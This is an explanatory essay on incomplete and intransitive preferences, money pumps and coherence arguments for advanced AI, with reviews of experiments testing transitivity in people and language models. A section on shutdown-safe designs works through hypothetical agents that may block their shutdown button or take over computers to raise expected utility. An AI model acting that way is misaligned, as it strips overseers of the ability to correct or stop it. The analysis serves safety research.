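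- They might act against their preference. He considers this irrational, because their preferences already reflect everything they care about.
- Adopting the plan might change their preferences. But if they have to change their preferences to escape exploitation, there was something wrong with the original ones. Changing them is also an extra option at the start, and an exploiter could attach a cost to it.
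- Adopting the plan might make them unable to deviate. This is hard to believe, since people can usually break their plans, and it also adds an option to the original problem.
- They might have a second-order preference for being steadfast. If this affects what they choose, it belongs among their ordinary preferences.
- They might care whether they reached an outcome by sticking to the plan. Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about this for its own sake once the reasons for the plan no longer apply.

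He calls a sixth version the Conservative Approach. The agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. This doesn't help the sugar-saving drinker, who prefers to deviate, but it is close to Thornley's policy and helps the coffee drinker. Gustafsson accepts that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required the Conservative Approach, but he denies that it does. At the last offer of the Precaution Money Pump, the agent has no preference between a and b at a charge. It had a reason to avoid the charge while it could still get b for free, but it no longer can.

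This may be a good reply if the question is what rationality requires, but it is a much weaker reply to a prediction about AI agents. Even if an agent may rationally take b at a charge, it won't necessarily do so, and an agent that reliably follows the policy never does. The policy also avoids the usual sunk-cost mistake of persisting with a course of action one would now prefer to abandon, because it applies only where the agent has no strict preference and has to choose somehow. In that situation, consulting a record of refused options is at least as sensible as tossing a coin.

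A more serious problem is that AI agents may not acquire the policy. An agent that can keep track of what it has refused could presumably rank its options instead, and a complete ranking may be simpler to learn and use. Thornley's argument undermines the first step of the coherence argument by showing that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation, but it doesn't show that advanced agents are likely to have such preferences.

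### Uncertainty and gambles

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the defence to decisions that involve chance. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss, or passes up a sure gain, when its preferences merely permit this. His choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, requires the agent to find the plans that are acceptable now and choose one that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of them.

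Agents that follow this rule are opportunistic even if they make a new plan at every step, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do afterwards. If they use backward induction, the result holds without that assumption. Petersen also shows that backward induction isn't enough if the agent ignores earlier options, because the underlying rule for choosing from a menu violates an expansion condition of the same kind as β. The coffee loop arises for the same reason, since cup c becomes permissible once the drinker has given up a.

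Petersen's proofs assume that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. The drinker meets this condition on the gap reading but not on the complete reading. The basic rule first removes every option that is strictly worse than another, then repeatedly removes anything indifferent to a removed option. On the complete reading, it removes c, then b, then a from the full menu of cups and leaves nothing, whereas on the gap reading it removes only c. A drinker with intransitive indifference can therefore get Petersen's protection by treating ties as gaps, without changing any strict preferences.

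Gambles raise a further problem that memory can't solve. Suppose one gamble gives b on heads and a on tails, with no charge. Another gives a on heads and b on tails, with a charge of 0.1 either way. However the coin lands, the exact drinker has no strict preference between the two results. But both gambles offer an even chance of each cup, and the second always costs 0.1 more. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires preferring the better gamble in cases like this, even though the agent would not prefer its result in either event.

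A drinker who applies the threshold to expected utility fails this test, because the gambles have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.8. But the test doesn't require completeness. The agent with two utility functions, which has a gap between a and b, passes as long as the charge lowers utility on both functions.

### Pressure towards coherence

A weaker version of the coherence argument claims only that training or self-modification pushes advanced agents towards coherence, not that they will be fully coherent.

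It is hard to say what agents are being pushed towards. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. The drinker who breaks ties by choosing the cup with less sugar picks in a cycle, but still maximises a utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly this history of picks. We can therefore predict something from coherence only if we restrict what the utility function can depend on, for example to the cups themselves.

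Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that the pressure towards goal-directed behaviour is real. An agent that becomes more coherent will probably resemble its old self with fewer conflicts, and is unlikely to acquire a strange utility function over histories. In her example, published by AI Impacts, a creature is indifferent to buying red balls at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. It is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. By the same reasoning, the coffee drinker would most likely adopt the hidden ranking of a over b over c.

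AI Impacts also lists conditions that must hold before an agent changes itself for this reason. The agent must be able to detect the incoherence and alter its own preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, and the agent must treat the loss as a reason to become coherent. AI Impacts concludes that there is generally an incentive for coherence, but that it may be so weak that it often doesn't matter.

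The third condition is doubtful for the coffee drinker. A drinker who has been round the loop has a reason to avoid going round again, but they can do so by remembering what they have refused, without changing their preferences. Pressure to avoid losses therefore need not make preferences transitive. An AI agent that never falls for a money pump might have transitive preferences, or it might just remember what it has refused.

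Philosophers have also questioned whether strong pressure to perform well will stop agents from being exploitable. Company boards operate in competitive markets, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. An agent that could be money-pumped loses nothing unless someone actually does it, and that requires knowing the agent's preferences and being able to supply the right goods. An exploiter can usually take advantage of an agent in other ways, such as lying to it or knowing more about the market, and these work just as well against expected-utility maximisers.

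Removing incoherence also has drawbacks. The effort could go into making the agent better at something else, and calculating expected utilities over detailed descriptions of the world can take an impractical amount of computation. An agent that designs its own successor could also give it coherent preferences that conflict with its own. Suppose the sugar-saving drinker builds a successor that ranks c over b over a. The successor will pay to exchange a for c, although its designer prefers a to c. These drawbacks suggest that advanced agents will approximate expected-utility maximisers mainly in situations where exploitation is likely and would cause large losses.

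Training can exert a different pressure, which doesn't depend on exploiters. Suppose developers score an agent's choices using the underlying utilities of 1.2, 0.6 and 0. An agent that chooses at random between a and b scores 0.3 less on average than one that always takes a. The difference is below the threshold for a single choice, but over thousands of choices it favours the second agent. This seems a better reason than money pumps to expect threshold agents to disappear in training. But if developers instead reward an agent for having no preference between certain outcomes, training will preserve that lack of preference.

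### How far threshold agents depart from maximisation

Suppose an agent with foresight keeps its threshold after training, and that one fixed threshold applies to everything it could end up with. As we saw, the agent then stays within that threshold of the best outcome. It isn't an expected-utility maximiser, so it is a counterexample to the coherence argument as literally stated, but it may behave very much like a maximiser.

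How closely the agent maximises utility depends on what the threshold applies to. Suppose the drinker chooses between a and b every day for a year, and the utilities add up. If the threshold of 1 applies to each day's choice separately, they may take b every time and lose 0.6 × 365 = 219 units. But if it applies to the year's total, they may take b on at most one day, because taking it twice would lose 1.2 units. An agent that plans far ahead and compares whole plans therefore has very little freedom in any single choice.

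A threshold would also do little to make Omohundro's chess robot safe. If taking over more computers raised the robot's expected utility by more than the threshold, it would strictly prefer to take them over. A small threshold allows only small departures from maximisation, and the predicted actions that people worry about have large payoffs.

Wider incompleteness, by contrast, puts no limit on how far a permissible option can fall short, because the agent's utility functions have no common unit. For the agent with two utility functions, one assigns 2 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, while the other assigns 1, 2 and 0. The agent may choose b over a, although b is the worst cup according to the first function. If we multiplied all the first function's values by 1,000, the loss from choosing b would rise from 2 to 2,000 on that function's scale, but the agent's preferences would stay the same, since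 it only checks whether both functions agree.

We can describe each of this agent's choices from {a, b} as maximising a weighted sum of the original functions. Choosing b fits any sum that gives the first function less than a third of the total weight, and choosing a fits any that gives it more. Only a weight of exactly one third makes both choices permissible, and it does so by making a and b equally good. A small charge on either cup would then make the other cup better, whereas for the actual agent both choices remain permissible after a small charge.

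### Why some researchers want incomplete preferences

That insensitivity to small changes makes gaps attractive to some AI safety researchers. An agent that strictly prefers to keep running has a reason to prevent shutdown, and one that strictly prefers to be shut down has a reason to cause it. Indifference would remove both reasons, but any small advantage on one side would restore a strict preference. Thornley has therefore proposed agents with a preferential gap between being shut down and continuing to run.

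A threshold agent would rarely be suitable, because the proposal needs gaps in the agent's preferences that remain however much it could achieve by running for longer. If running for longer is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0 and the threshold is 1, the agent strictly prefers to keep running.

It also needs the preference gaps to persist under the policies that protect agents from exploitation. A drinker who follows Thornley's policy and has given up a will always take b over c, as if they strictly preferred b. An agent that has refused enough options might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern and argues that it is limited. If the agent knows all the choices ahead, its policy only carries out a plan the agent chose freely at the start. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts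 walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay.

Petersen proves that when an agent encounters choices it had not thought of, trammelling occurs only if new outcomes become available. Even then, trammelling is limited. Suppose the outcomes fall into groups, and the agent can compare outcomes within each group but not across groups. However many choices it faces, the number of outcomes between which it chooses arbitrarily will never fall below the number of groups.

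A reader of Petersen's article objected that this doesn't address the shutdown problem. If an agent arbitrarily selects a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then acts as if it preferred that outcome, it may prevent people from pressing the button. Petersen replied that what the agent could permissibly have chosen at the start still matters, because it shows whether the agent had a preference between the outcomes.

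But the absence of a preference may not be enough to stop the agent from interfering with its shutdown button. Suppose one of its utility functions assigns 10 to running and 0 to shutdown, the other assigns 0 and 10, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 5 on both functions. If blocking it lowers utility by 1, blocking is worth 9 on the first function and −1 on the second. The agent has a gap between these two actions, so it may do either. Its designers would need a further rule that stops it from giving up utility to influence the button, and neither incomplete preferences nor a policy about refused options supplies one.

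## Do people and AI systems choose transitively?

The arguments so far concern which preferences agents should have or will come to have. Experiments can show what people and current AI systems choose, but most offer two options at a time and require the agent to pick one. The agent's choices can form a cycle because its preferences are cyclic, because it is indifferent between some options and breaks ties arbitrarily, or because it has a transitive ranking but makes mistakes or changes that ranking between questions.

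### What one answer per pair leaves out

A single forced choice from each pair can't reveal an indifference threshold. *Extracting preference relations from data* points out that every pair then has exactly one winner, so the recorded relation must be complete and asymmetric. If a coffee drinker tosses a coin whenever two cups tie, her choices will look like a strict ranking or a strict cycle, but never like intransitive indifference.

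Repeating each pair many times gives frequencies, which contain more information:

| Person choosing | a over b | b over c | a over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar-saving drinker (a strict cycle) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee drinker who tosses a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Someone who ranks a, b, c and errs one time in ten | 9/10 | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Someone who ranks b, a, c half the time and a, c, b otherwise | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

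The second and fourth rows are identical, although the fourth person is never indifferent. Adding the full menu doesn't separate the coffee drinker from the fourth person, since both take a half the time, b half the time and c never. Allowing the answer "either" would separate them, because only the coffee drinker would use it. The pattern of picks within a round would too, as long as the fourth person keeps one ranking for the whole round and therefore never produces a cycle. Neither method shows whether the coffee drinker is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Testing that requires a soured option, such as the same cup at a small charge.

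Larger menus are more useful than pairs for detecting mistakes. The coffee drinker takes c from {b, c} half the time but never from {a, b, c}, where they still take b. Someone who ranks the cups a, b, c and makes occasional mistakes would probably sometimes take c from both menus. Choices from pairs alone can't show this difference or test β.

### Noise and changing rankings

For decades, the standard test of repeated choices was weak stochastic transitivity. To pass, an agent that chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, must also choose x over z at least half the time. The coin-tossing coffee drinker fails because half the time they choose c over b, and half the time b over a, but they never choose c over a.

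Someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can fail it too. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine an academic who always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days. From nearest to farthest, the places are A, B, C on the first day, B, C, A on the second and C, A, B on the third. She therefore chooses A over B on two of the three days, and likewise B over C and C over A. These choices form a majority cycle like the committee's, with one person on different days in place of different voters.

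Regenwetter and colleagues prefer a mixture model, in which the agent has some strict ranking at each choice but the ranking may vary. Write P(x, y) for the probability of choosing x over y. The model implies that, for any three options,

P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

In a single ranking, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1. If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z, so the left side is at most 1. Its average over rankings is therefore also at most 1. For up to five options, these triangle inequalities are also sufficient for the mixture model. The academic satisfies them, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A colleague who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, but A over C only 70 per cent of the time, satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but violates the mixture model, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

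The mixture model also allows for the coffee drinker, whose indifference is intransitive. Any agent that has transitive strict preferences and tosses a fair coin for ties satisfies the triangle inequalities. The sum could exceed 1 only if x P y and y P z held without x P z, or if one of these preferences held, the other pair was tied, and z P x. Transitive strict preference rules out both cases. Passing the test is therefore evidence against strict cycles but not against intransitive indifference.

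Satisfying the inequalities isn't conclusive evidence against cycles either. Suppose someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a on half the days, and has the reverse cycle on the others. They choose each option in every pair half the time, which satisfies the inequalities, although their preferences are never transitive. It therefore helps to look at whole patterns of answers as well as the frequencies for each pair. Birnbaum's *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) contrasts Regenwetter and colleagues' approach with another way of analysing choices.

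### Tversky's gambles

The most influential evidence for intransitive preferences comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. In his main experiment, eight students chose between gambles with these chances and prizes:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 |
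| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

Each student saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between to make earlier answers harder to remember.

Tversky thought that people might choose by a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, in which they first compare the chances of winning. If these differ by more than a threshold, they take the gamble with the better chance, and otherwise they take the one with the larger prize. Someone who ignores a difference of 1/24 but not one of 4/24 prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E, but E to A. The threshold is like the coffee drinker's, but choosing by prize turns each tie into a strict preference and so creates a cycle, just as saving sugar does.

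Tversky used weak stochastic transitivity as his test and concluded that people could behave intransitively. Regenwetter and colleagues object that failing this test doesn't imply intransitive preferences, as the academic's choices show. They add that choices near 50 per cent easily produce majority cycles by chance in small samples. With 20 repeats of each choice, for instance, the coin-tossing coffee drinker has about a 17 per cent chance of picking b over a most of the time and also c over b most of the time. When Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed Tversky's data with the correct distribution in 1985, only one of his violations was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted at least 110 later studies that still cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

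They then applied the mixture model to 107 data sets, each containing many people's answers. Only 12 fell outside the model's limits, and only four did so significantly at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. They also analysed studies that, like Tversky's, followed individuals over repeated choices, including a new experiment of their own, and again found no more violations than chance would produce. *Risky decision making*, a 2016 article, reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern had failed and that few participants' choices fitted a lexicographic semiorder.

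The dispute is partly about which models to compare. A Bayesian reanalysis in 2005 favoured Tversky's conclusions over the alternatives it considered, but Regenwetter and colleagues reply that those alternatives didn't include the mixture model. Their model has the advantage of separating variability from intransitivity. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied it to people with damage to part of the frontal lobe, who chose 15 times from each of ten pairs, and found that their preferences were unstable but transitive.

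There is thus little evidence that strict cycles are common in people's preferences. The evidence is much less informative about the coffee drinker, because forced choices don't let people report a tie. Regenwetter and colleagues themselves consider it unrealistic to rule out indifference between gambles with complicated trade-offs.

### Estimating a threshold

To find a threshold, we need a model of how people choose when options differ by less than that threshold. In 1959 Luce proposed a rule that gives each option a positive weight and a probability of being chosen proportional to that weight. Under this rule no option has a probability of zero, so a drinker would sometimes choose c over a.

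Horan, in *Extended Luce Rules*, studies a two-stage version. A semiorder first removes every option that is clearly worse than another on the menu, and Luce's rule then chooses among the rest. Suppose that cups a, b and c have weights of 4, 2 and 1, and that the drinker notices a difference only when one weight is more than three times another:

| Menu | Luce's rule alone | With the semiorder first |
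|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a 2/3, b 1/3 | a 2/3, b 1/3 |
| {b, c} | b 2/3, c 1/3 | b 2/3, c 1/3 |
| {a, c} | a 4/5, c 1/5 | a 1 |
| {a, b, c} | a 4/7, b 2/7, c 1/7 | a 2/3, b 1/3 |

We can infer the threshold from the zero frequencies and the hidden ranking of a over b over c from the others. Horan proves that a model of this kind, in which both stages use the same weights, follows from three axioms Luce stated in 1959.

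However, Horan notes that an observer may never see an option chosen only because the sample is small. If a person has a one-in-fifty chance of choosing an option each time, there is about a two-thirds chance that they never choose it in 20 repeats. The experimenter can then mistake a rare choice for an impossible one and infer a threshold from what is only noise.

*Eliciting the Just-Noticeable Difference* (Dziewulski 2016) estimates thresholds from ordinary shopping, where each household makes only one choice from each budget. Suppose a household buys basket x one week, when it could have bought y and kept 5 per cent of its money. The next week it buys y, when it could have bought x and kept 5 per cent. Economists usually count this as a revealed-preference cycle, because the household chose each basket when the other was cheaper.

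A threshold can explain these purchases. In the first week, the household could have bought a version of y about 5.3 per cent larger instead of x. If it always noticed an increase of that size, the larger version would be more than one threshold better than y. But the household chose x, so the larger version was at most one threshold better than x, which means x had a higher utility than y. The second week's purchase implies the opposite. The contradiction disappears if the household needs an increase of more than 5.3 per cent to be sure of noticing it.

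Dziewulski applied this method to supermarket records for 494 households, 396 of which made purchases that violated the usual consistency condition. The median threshold needed to explain those violations was about 7 per cent. This is a small departure from ordinary utility maximisation, but it may not be a limit on what shoppers notice, because a large enough threshold can explain any set of purchases, including those of a household whose members take turns to shop or whose tastes change. The 7 per cent figure is best read as a measure of how inconsistent the purchases were, and as the shoppers' threshold if the model is right.

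### Early tests on language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are much easier to question repeatedly than people. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) had ten models compare the coherence of summaries, the relevance of documents to a query, and the order of events in a story. They counted how many samples of five items contained no cycle. If a model picked at random from every pair, only about 12 per cent of samples would be free of cycles.

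When the models answered directly, between 68 and 97 per cent of samples passed, depending on the model and the task. But many answers changed when the two items swapped places. Mistral-7B's judgements of summaries had no cycle in 95 per cent of samples, yet it gave the same verdict in both orders for only 60 per cent of pairs. These results are compatible because a model that always picks the first item, without comparing the two, still produces a perfectly transitive ranking if the experimenter numbers the items and always puts the lower number first.

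*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examined whether utility-like structures emerge as AI models become larger. It fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a utility plus random noise and so treats any cycle as noise around a single ranking.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven models with publicly available parameters. Each task had 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs, and the study presented each pair in both orders and with four wordings. Two tasks had correct answers (which city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life). The others asked which joke was funnier and which person a runaway car should hit.

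Chawla and colleagues test for strong stochastic transitivity: if x ranks above y and y above z, the model should choose x over z at least as often as it chooses x over y or y over z. In nearly all cases, violations were larger than independent noise around one ranking could explain. They remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B favoured sacrificing a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

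A threshold like the coffee drinker's doesn't explain these violations. If an agent has semiorder preferences and tosses a fair coin for ties, it satisfies the condition, because it never finds options further apart in its hidden ranking harder to tell apart than closer ones. Chawla and colleagues propose instead that a model has several rankings and uses one of them for each answer. In the car dilemmas, their fitted number of rankings, weighted by how often each is used, ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

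They interpret this as evidence of plural values, but OLMo 3 7B also needed about 4.9 rankings for city populations, which have only one correct order. The need for several rankings can therefore come from confused knowledge as well as competing values.

### Gambles and moral choices

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, 2026) gave Tversky's gambles to 20 models with publicly available parameters. They used three of his sets and two later ones, each with five gambles, and described the chances and prizes in six formats. For each choice between two gambles, they recorded the probability that the model would begin its answer with each gamble's label, rather than collecting repeated answers.

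Each model faced 30 combinations of gambles and formats. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 9 to 30 of them, depending on the model. Writing the same chances of winning as percentages rather than fractions raised the average pass rate from 70 to 78 per cent.

Song and colleagues also looked for Tversky's cycle in 6,000 groups of three gambles. They found 222 cycles in the direction that a lexicographic semiorder predicts and 108 in the opposite direction. Cycles in the predicted direction were more common in 14 of the 20 models, and Qwen 3 30B alone produced 54 of the 222. Song and colleagues report that the models violated transitivity far more often than people do with these gambles. But the count of cycles includes some in which the model barely favours one gamble over another, so it doesn't show that the models follow a lexicographic semiorder.

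Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested more recent commercial systems between January and April 2026. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 which of two acts was morally worse. The acts violated seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being, which gives 21 pairs. With six levels of severity and both orders of presentation, each model answered 12 sets of 21 questions:

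| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | Every pair decided at 90% or more, in line with one ranking | Mixture of strict rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| All five models | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

Only 0.24 per cent of all possible patterns of strict answers to 21 such questions are transitive, so passing 36 sets out of 60 is far better than chance. The low score in the middle column isn't evidence of intransitivity, because an agent that is indifferent between any two acts will fail that test.

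The results in the last column are more troubling. In a hypothetical example from Wasson and colleagues, a model always picks x over y and y over z but picks x over z only half the time, so the set passes the first test and fails the last. If we read these frequencies as preferences, x P y and y P z but x I z. Strict preference itself is then intransitive, which is harder to defend than the coffee drinker's intransitive indifference.

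### Prompt order and forced answers

In 26 of Wasson and colleagues' 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two acts changed the ranking or which groups of three acts violated transitivity. In one of Grok's sets, the violation of physical care went from the worst of the seven acts to the second least bad. The order in which acts are presented doesn't affect how wrong they are, so these rankings can't be stable moral preferences.

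Averaging the two orders doesn't always solve the problem. A model that always picks the first option has a probability of one half for every pair after averaging, so it passes both weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture test without having shown any preference. Averaging over different questions can also mislead. Gemini failed the mixture test on all 12 of its sets, but the average of those sets passed. Four of the five models had similar average rankings, with violations of physical care at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any of the model's individual sets.

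Forcing a choice hides ties in models as it does in people. Wasson and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number, and Gemini's probability of answering "both" or "neither" never exceeded 0.074 per cent. That low probability reflects the instruction at least as much as the model's preferences. Chawla and colleagues observe that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases or say they are picking at random. They represent this behaviour as a coin toss, but it might be the closest these experiments come to an answer of "either".

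All four studies use pairs, so they can't show whether language models satisfy α or β. One could test β for the cups by asking a model to choose repeatedly from {b, c} and from {a, b, c}. The test should present the options in every order and give the model an explicit way to accept more than one.

### From single answers to long tasks

Another part of Song and colleagues' study comes closest to testing an agent that has built up a history during a long task. They gave 12 of their models a record of the ten most recent choices before each new question. The number of passes on weak stochastic transitivity fell for every model, from an average of 22.7 out of 30 to 11.1. The results also depended heavily on the order of the questions. For Llama 2 13B, the number of passes on the mixture test ranged from 0 to 30 across ten orders.

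These models became less consistent when they had a record of their past choices, which matters for Thornley's policy about refused options because the policy needs such a record. But the 12 models were fairly small, and nobody told them to follow the policy. The gambles were also hypothetical, so no choice affected what a model held or could choose next.

First-word probabilities also don't show what a system would choose after thinking. Wasson and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning because they couldn't extract the probabilities once a model had reasoned, and they leave open whether deliberation would help. Liu and colleagues tested older models and found that asking for written reasoning before each answer lowered transitivity in 29 of 30 combinations of model and task and left it unchanged in the other. They suggest that the models may have applied different standards to different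 comparisons. Systems trained to reason at length might do better, or they might also use a different standard each time.

Such answers don't show whether an agent can be exploited. An agent whose answers form a stable cycle might notice where a series of trades was leading and refuse, while one with transitive answers might still be exploitable because it chooses differently when comparing whole plans. To find out, one would have to give the agent something it values, offer it a series of swaps like the coffee loop, and see whether it pays to get back what it started with.
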